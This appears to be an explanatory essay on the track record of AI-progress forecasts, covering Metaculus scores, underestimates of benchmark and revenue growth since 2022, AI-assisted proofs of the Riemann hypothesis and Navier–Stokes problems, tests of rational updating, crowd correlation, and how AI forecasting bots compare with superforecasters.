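The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to whole probability curves. For a date question, it treats "will it have happened by then?" as a separate yes/no question for every date in the range and averages the Brier scores. The community prediction beat a know-nothing forecast by 17% on yes/no questions, where that forecast is 50%, and by 44% on the others, where it is a flat curve.

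Critics had called a Brier score of 0.207 close to chance. Metaculus replied that even a perfect forecaster scores badly on uncertain questions. If an event has a 70% chance and the forecaster says 70%, the expected score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. In a simulation that assumed the crowd's probabilities were exactly right, the crowd still scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. This answers the criticism, but 64 questions are too few to establish that the crowd's probabilities were right.

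The 44% improvement is measured against a flat curve, which anyone who can rule out part of a question's range will beat easily. The scores also average over the whole time each question was open, including the days just before the answer became known. A co-author of the study wrote in the comments that the crowd had been overconfident on the number and date questions where it did worst. If the crowd is also overconfident about general AI, the quartile dates are too close together.

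Forecasts several years ahead are harder to check. Open Philanthropy (2023) commissioned 111 AI questions from Metaculus in 2019, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, only 69 had resolved unambiguously, and questions with the shortest horizons tend to resolve first.

Early studies found no clear tendency for forecasters to expect AI progress too soon or too late. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) describes a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that Metaculus users expected progress too soon. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, researchers in AI Impacts' 2016 survey dated six milestones too early and six too late.

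### Underestimates since 2022

Later forecasts were more often too slow. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity, 38 of which have now resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to four AI results that then happened:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
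| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The forecasters who underestimated AI progress were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. So a general habit of underestimating technology doesn't explain their mistake about AI.

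The LEAP panel made similar mistakes. In late 2025, its median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems at the time, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

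In spring 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, up from a starting point of 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed. The experts' forecast implied that the time horizon would double about every seven months, but the AI Futures Project had just cut its estimate of the doubling time to between 4 and 4.5 months.

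Forecasters who expected general AI soon predicted benchmark results more accurately. Epoch AI scored 421 people's forecasts of the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most of these people were recruited through a newsletter and social media, and half of the 421 expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
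| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Their benchmark forecasts were fairly good, with one clear underestimate and one small overestimate. But even this group missed almost half of the revenue.

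Todd compared several groups in October 2026 and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, and experts somewhat less. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they had reached $100 billion by July. In August 2025, Todd himself forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

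Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. He placed his forecasts about halfway between the fast trend since 2024 and the slower one before it, but the fast trend continued. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as a small step, when on a steady trend it is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings.

He finds that only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. His rule of thumb is that what they promise in six months takes six to 18 months. Some of their claims were much further off. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* cites Elon Musk's prediction in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. No such system had appeared by then. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost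 all things" by 2026 or 2027, a deadline that has not yet passed.

Todd checked forecasts for the end of 2026 before the year was over, which makes underestimates look more common than they are. An overestimate can't be proved wrong until the year ends, but an underestimate can be by April. He acknowledges that his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies may turn out too high. This bias can't explain the FrontierMath result, though, which came more than three years earlier than he forecast.

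The number of misses also exaggerates the evidence against the forecasters, because AI abilities tend to improve together. If the four results in the 2022 tournament had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would make all four happening a 1-in-32,000 event:

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

If a gold medal guaranteed the other three, the chance of all four would be 2.3%, or 1 in 43. The forecast would still be a bad miss, but good forecasters will occasionally have one.

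According to Astral Codex Ten, some experts regard the underestimates from 2022 to 2026 as one large correlated error and expect future forecasts to be less biased. Others suspect that good forecasters' usual method, which is to start from how often something has happened before and adjust slightly, works badly for AI. The second explanation seems more likely, because the LEAP panel was still underestimating progress in spring 2026, after several years of similar surprises.

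### The forecasts about famous mathematics problems

The largest apparent miss is the researchers' median forecast, from December 2024, that AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it. Todd noted in October that formal validation could take several years.

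The evidence became much stronger on 20 November, when the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He developed the proof with Claude and wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines and that independent mathematicians verified it with several checkers the next day.

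Lean can check that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but someone still has to confirm that the statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. On 25 November, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* wrote that nobody outside Alpöge's team had reported confirming this. A week later, IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that two Lean organisations had certified both the statement and the proof on 21 November. The later report is more specific and probably right. The Clay Mathematics Institute hadn't decided whether to award its prize.

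Alpöge and a colleague also announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on 20 November. Two days later, nobody outside their team had checked it, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

It is debatable whether AI solved the Riemann hypothesis by itself, because Alpöge chose the approach before Claude, in his words, "far outpaced" him. People were also close to solving both the Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes without AI, and one mathematician had privately shared a rival draft proof of the former months earlier. The researchers who said 2054 may therefore have overestimated how hard the problems were as well as underestimated AI.

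Their median doesn't show how surprised they should be, because they could still have given 2026 some probability. Other forecasters gave figures that are easier to judge. Todd had put the chance at 7% by December 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten, leading human and AI forecasters gave it 5% for 2026 as late as that summer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040.

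### Whether the dates for general AI are too late

Forecasts of general AI may also be too late. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, and if their dates for general AI assume the same slow progress, those dates should be earlier.

The doubtful assumption is that benchmarks measure progress towards general AI. Like Naam, Epoch AI points out that benchmark tasks, including those in RE-Bench, are much tidier than real work. The publication Understanding AI suggests that a model's ability to solve the hardest mathematics problems might not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so the model might struggle to plan a wedding.

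Some people expect general AI late because they read less into benchmark scores than others do, and they may still forecast those scores accurately. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and people who expected it later forecast benchmarks about equally well. Fast progress on benchmarks therefore doesn't refute a late date if the forecaster had already allowed for it.

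How far a forecast date should move depends on how long the forecaster expected each step to take. Suppose Omar expects general AI to take 20 years, with ten for the abilities that benchmarks measure and then ten for everything else, such as learning on the job. If benchmark progress is twice as fast as he assumed, the first part takes five years and the total falls to 15. The total would fall to ten only if the rest also went twice as fast.

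Revenue is some evidence that the rest is speeding up too, because customers pay for useful work rather than test scores. It isn't decisive, since a product can earn a lot by helping people with jobs it can't do alone.

The argument is stronger for the Metaculus dates than for the LEAP or AI Impacts dates, because Metaculus defines general AI largely by tests. But the tests most likely to delay the Metaculus dates are passing an adversarial Turing test, assembling a model car and playing an old video game, and none of these is covered by the benchmarks on which forecasters underestimated progress.

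A forecaster's record on short-range questions may also be a poor guide to their long-range views. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant link between short-run accuracy and beliefs about risks by 2100. Individual forecasters did not beat a rule that extended current trends.

A more direct test will come in 2030, when the tournament resolves its question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

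### How a rational series of forecasts moves

Changes in a forecast can be evidence about its quality even before the answer is known. As with the crowd's chance of weakly general AI by June 2030, a rational forecaster's probability for a fixed date should equal the average of the values it might take next:

P(today) = E[P(tomorrow)]

Suppose Rosa gives general AI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and she expects a report next month to move her forecast to either 60% or 20%. She should consider the two equally likely, because only then does their average match her current 40%. If she thinks the move to 60% is more likely, she should raise her forecast now. A forecaster whose probabilities keep moving in the same direction is probably underreacting to the evidence.

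However, one series of rising forecasts doesn't prove underreaction, because if general AI does arrive in 2030, even a perfect forecaster's probability has to climb to 100%. A convincing test needs many separate events, across which a good forecaster's rises and falls should balance. The benchmark forecasts are therefore better evidence of underreaction than the dates for general AI, although correlated benchmarks provide fewer separate events than scores.

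Forecasters can also move too much. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, devised a test for this, which compares two quantities for a series of probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on:

movement = (p₂ − p₁)² + (p₃ − p₂)² + …

uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

For a rational forecaster, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Rosa's movement is 0.2² = 0.04 whether she goes up or down. Her uncertainty starts at 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and it stays there if she moves to 60% or falls to 0.16 if she moves to 20%. The average is 0.20, so the expected fall is also 0.04.

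If Rosa instead swings between 40% and 60% every month for a year, her movement is 12 × 0.04 = 0.48, but her uncertainty hasn't fallen, so she keeps changing her mind without learning anything. But Augenblick and Rabin's test requires a lot of movement to rule out bad luck in a single series. The cut-off for someone who starts at 50% is 2.69, which takes 68 swings of 20 percentage points to reach.

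Linear interpolation from the crowd's published medians and quartiles gives a rough series for general AI by the end of 2032:

| Reading | Chance by the end of 2032 |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | 52% |
| Early 2025 | 57% |
| August 2025 | 51% |
| October 2025 | 48% |
| October 2026 | 59% |

The movement is 0.019 and uncertainty fell by 0.008, so the crowd moved about two and a half times as much as the rule predicts. But Augenblick and Rabin advise using their main test only when total movement is at least 3, and this series has less than a hundredth of that. The test also has almost no power when forecasts are near 50%, because any change there reduces uncertainty by about as much as it adds movement. The series therefore can't show whether the crowd overreacted.

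The median dates can't be tested this way, because the significance of a shift depends on how widely the probability is spread across dates. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a series of expected values can swing widely and still be rational, and the same is true of median dates.

Evidence from other subjects suggests that overreaction is common. Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than 3,000 people and found 20% more movement than the rule allows. When they removed very brief fluctuations from prices in a large sports-betting market, the prices followed the rule closely.

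Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If the Metaculus crowd behaves the same way, it probably overreacts to a disappointing product launch and underreacts to a lasting change in the speed of progress. Small monthly changes in its forecast date would then deserve little attention, and a large shift might still be too small.

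### Whether linked forecasts agree

Forecasts of related events should also be consistent with one another. In October 2026 they weren't, because the date for weakly general AI plus the forecast gap to superintelligence fell before the date for general AI. Metaculus shows all three forecasts on a single page from late 2024, and other readings allow the same check:

| Reading | Weakly general AI | Months to superintelligence | Implied date of superintelligence | First general AI |
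|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | 42.6 | Mid-2029 | October 2031 |
| Late 2024 | October 2027 | 42.2 | April 2031 | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | 32.8 | July 2030 | June 2033 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | 28.1 | January 2030 | November 2030 |

Superintelligence comes before general AI every time, by between ten months and almost three years. The inconsistency has therefore lasted since at least 2023.

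Adding the median waits for weakly general AI and then for superintelligence puts superintelligence before general AI, partly because adding medians tends to give too early a date when the forecasts have long tails. If the two waits forecast in October 2026 are independent and each has a constant monthly chance of ending, the median total wait is 44 months, not the 38 given by adding the medians. That puts superintelligence in mid-2030, still about four months before general AI.

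The robot test or differences between the crowds could explain the rest, so every forecaster could still be consistent. But quoting the general AI date as the crowd's view of when machines will match human intelligence can mislead, because forecasts by the same site's users imply an earlier date for machines that far surpass it.

### How many independent opinions there are

Combining many people's forecasts can cancel out their individual errors, but not the errors they share. In the 2022 tournament, the median of everyone's answers was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters, yet the group still underestimated AI.

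Even a weak correlation matters in a large crowd. If n people have equally large errors and the correlation between any two people's errors is r, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent people:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the errors of 1,800 forecasters had a pairwise correlation of just 0.1, the crowd would be equivalent to about ten independent forecasters. Doubling its size would hardly change that number. The real correlation on Metaculus is unknown, and giving more weight to recent forecasts reduces the effective size of the crowd further.

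Forecasters may make the same mistakes because, like the small modelling teams, they share data and arguments. On Metaculus, they can also see the crowd's current forecast and move towards it. This herding can make a crowd look more certain than its members would be if they worked alone. When Metaculus tested AI forecasters against professionals, it hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them.

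Self-selection is another problem, because people who think AI will soon change the world are more likely to forecast it in their spare time. Among Epoch AI's participants, for example, about three-quarters gave at least a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, and most of those with experience in AI had five years or less.

Inviting panelists reduces self-selection, but the panelists can still share blind spots. They also disagree with one another. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

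### What AI forecasters can add

AI systems now forecast short-range events about as well as skilled people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. But the superforecasters last answered questions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time.

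In a more direct comparison by Metaculus in spring 2026, ten professionals and the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions, most of which resolved within months. The professionals won by 1.25 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain. A year earlier, professionals had won by 20 points per question. On 5 September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest with a four-month horizon, although Hindustan Times noted that the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best.

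Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* examines the limits of the benchmark, whose questions have horizons from a week to ten years. The company's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that the questions resolved so far mostly concern short periods and subjects with plenty of data. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the dispute, but its point about horizons is correct and matters a great deal for forecasts of general AI.

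Other evidence in Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* is out of date. It says that Metaculus professionals led the bots "by a large margin" in every contest, which was no longer true in spring 2026. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, treats the recent results as closer to exhibition matches than proof that the bots match people, but says that skilled people now find the bots hard to beat.

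Success on short-range questions may even encourage habits that work badly for forecasting AI. Metaculus told its own bots in their prompt that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. That advice made sense in a contest where two-thirds of the yes/no questions resolved "no". On questions about the speed of AI progress, it could lead bots to repeat the mistake human forecasters have been making since 2022, which is to expect progress to be slower than it turns out to be.

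Telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't solve the problem. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that the system just raises its estimates on every AI question without working out the implications.

Testing long-range forecasting skill directly would take decades. Astral Codex Ten describes a possible shortcut, which is to remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI and ask it to forecast what happened next. Researchers could then score long-range forecasts without waiting, but they would have to be sure that the training data contained no hint of later events. Even then, a good record on wars and elections might not carry over to forecasts about AI, where forecasters with excellent records have often underestimated progress.
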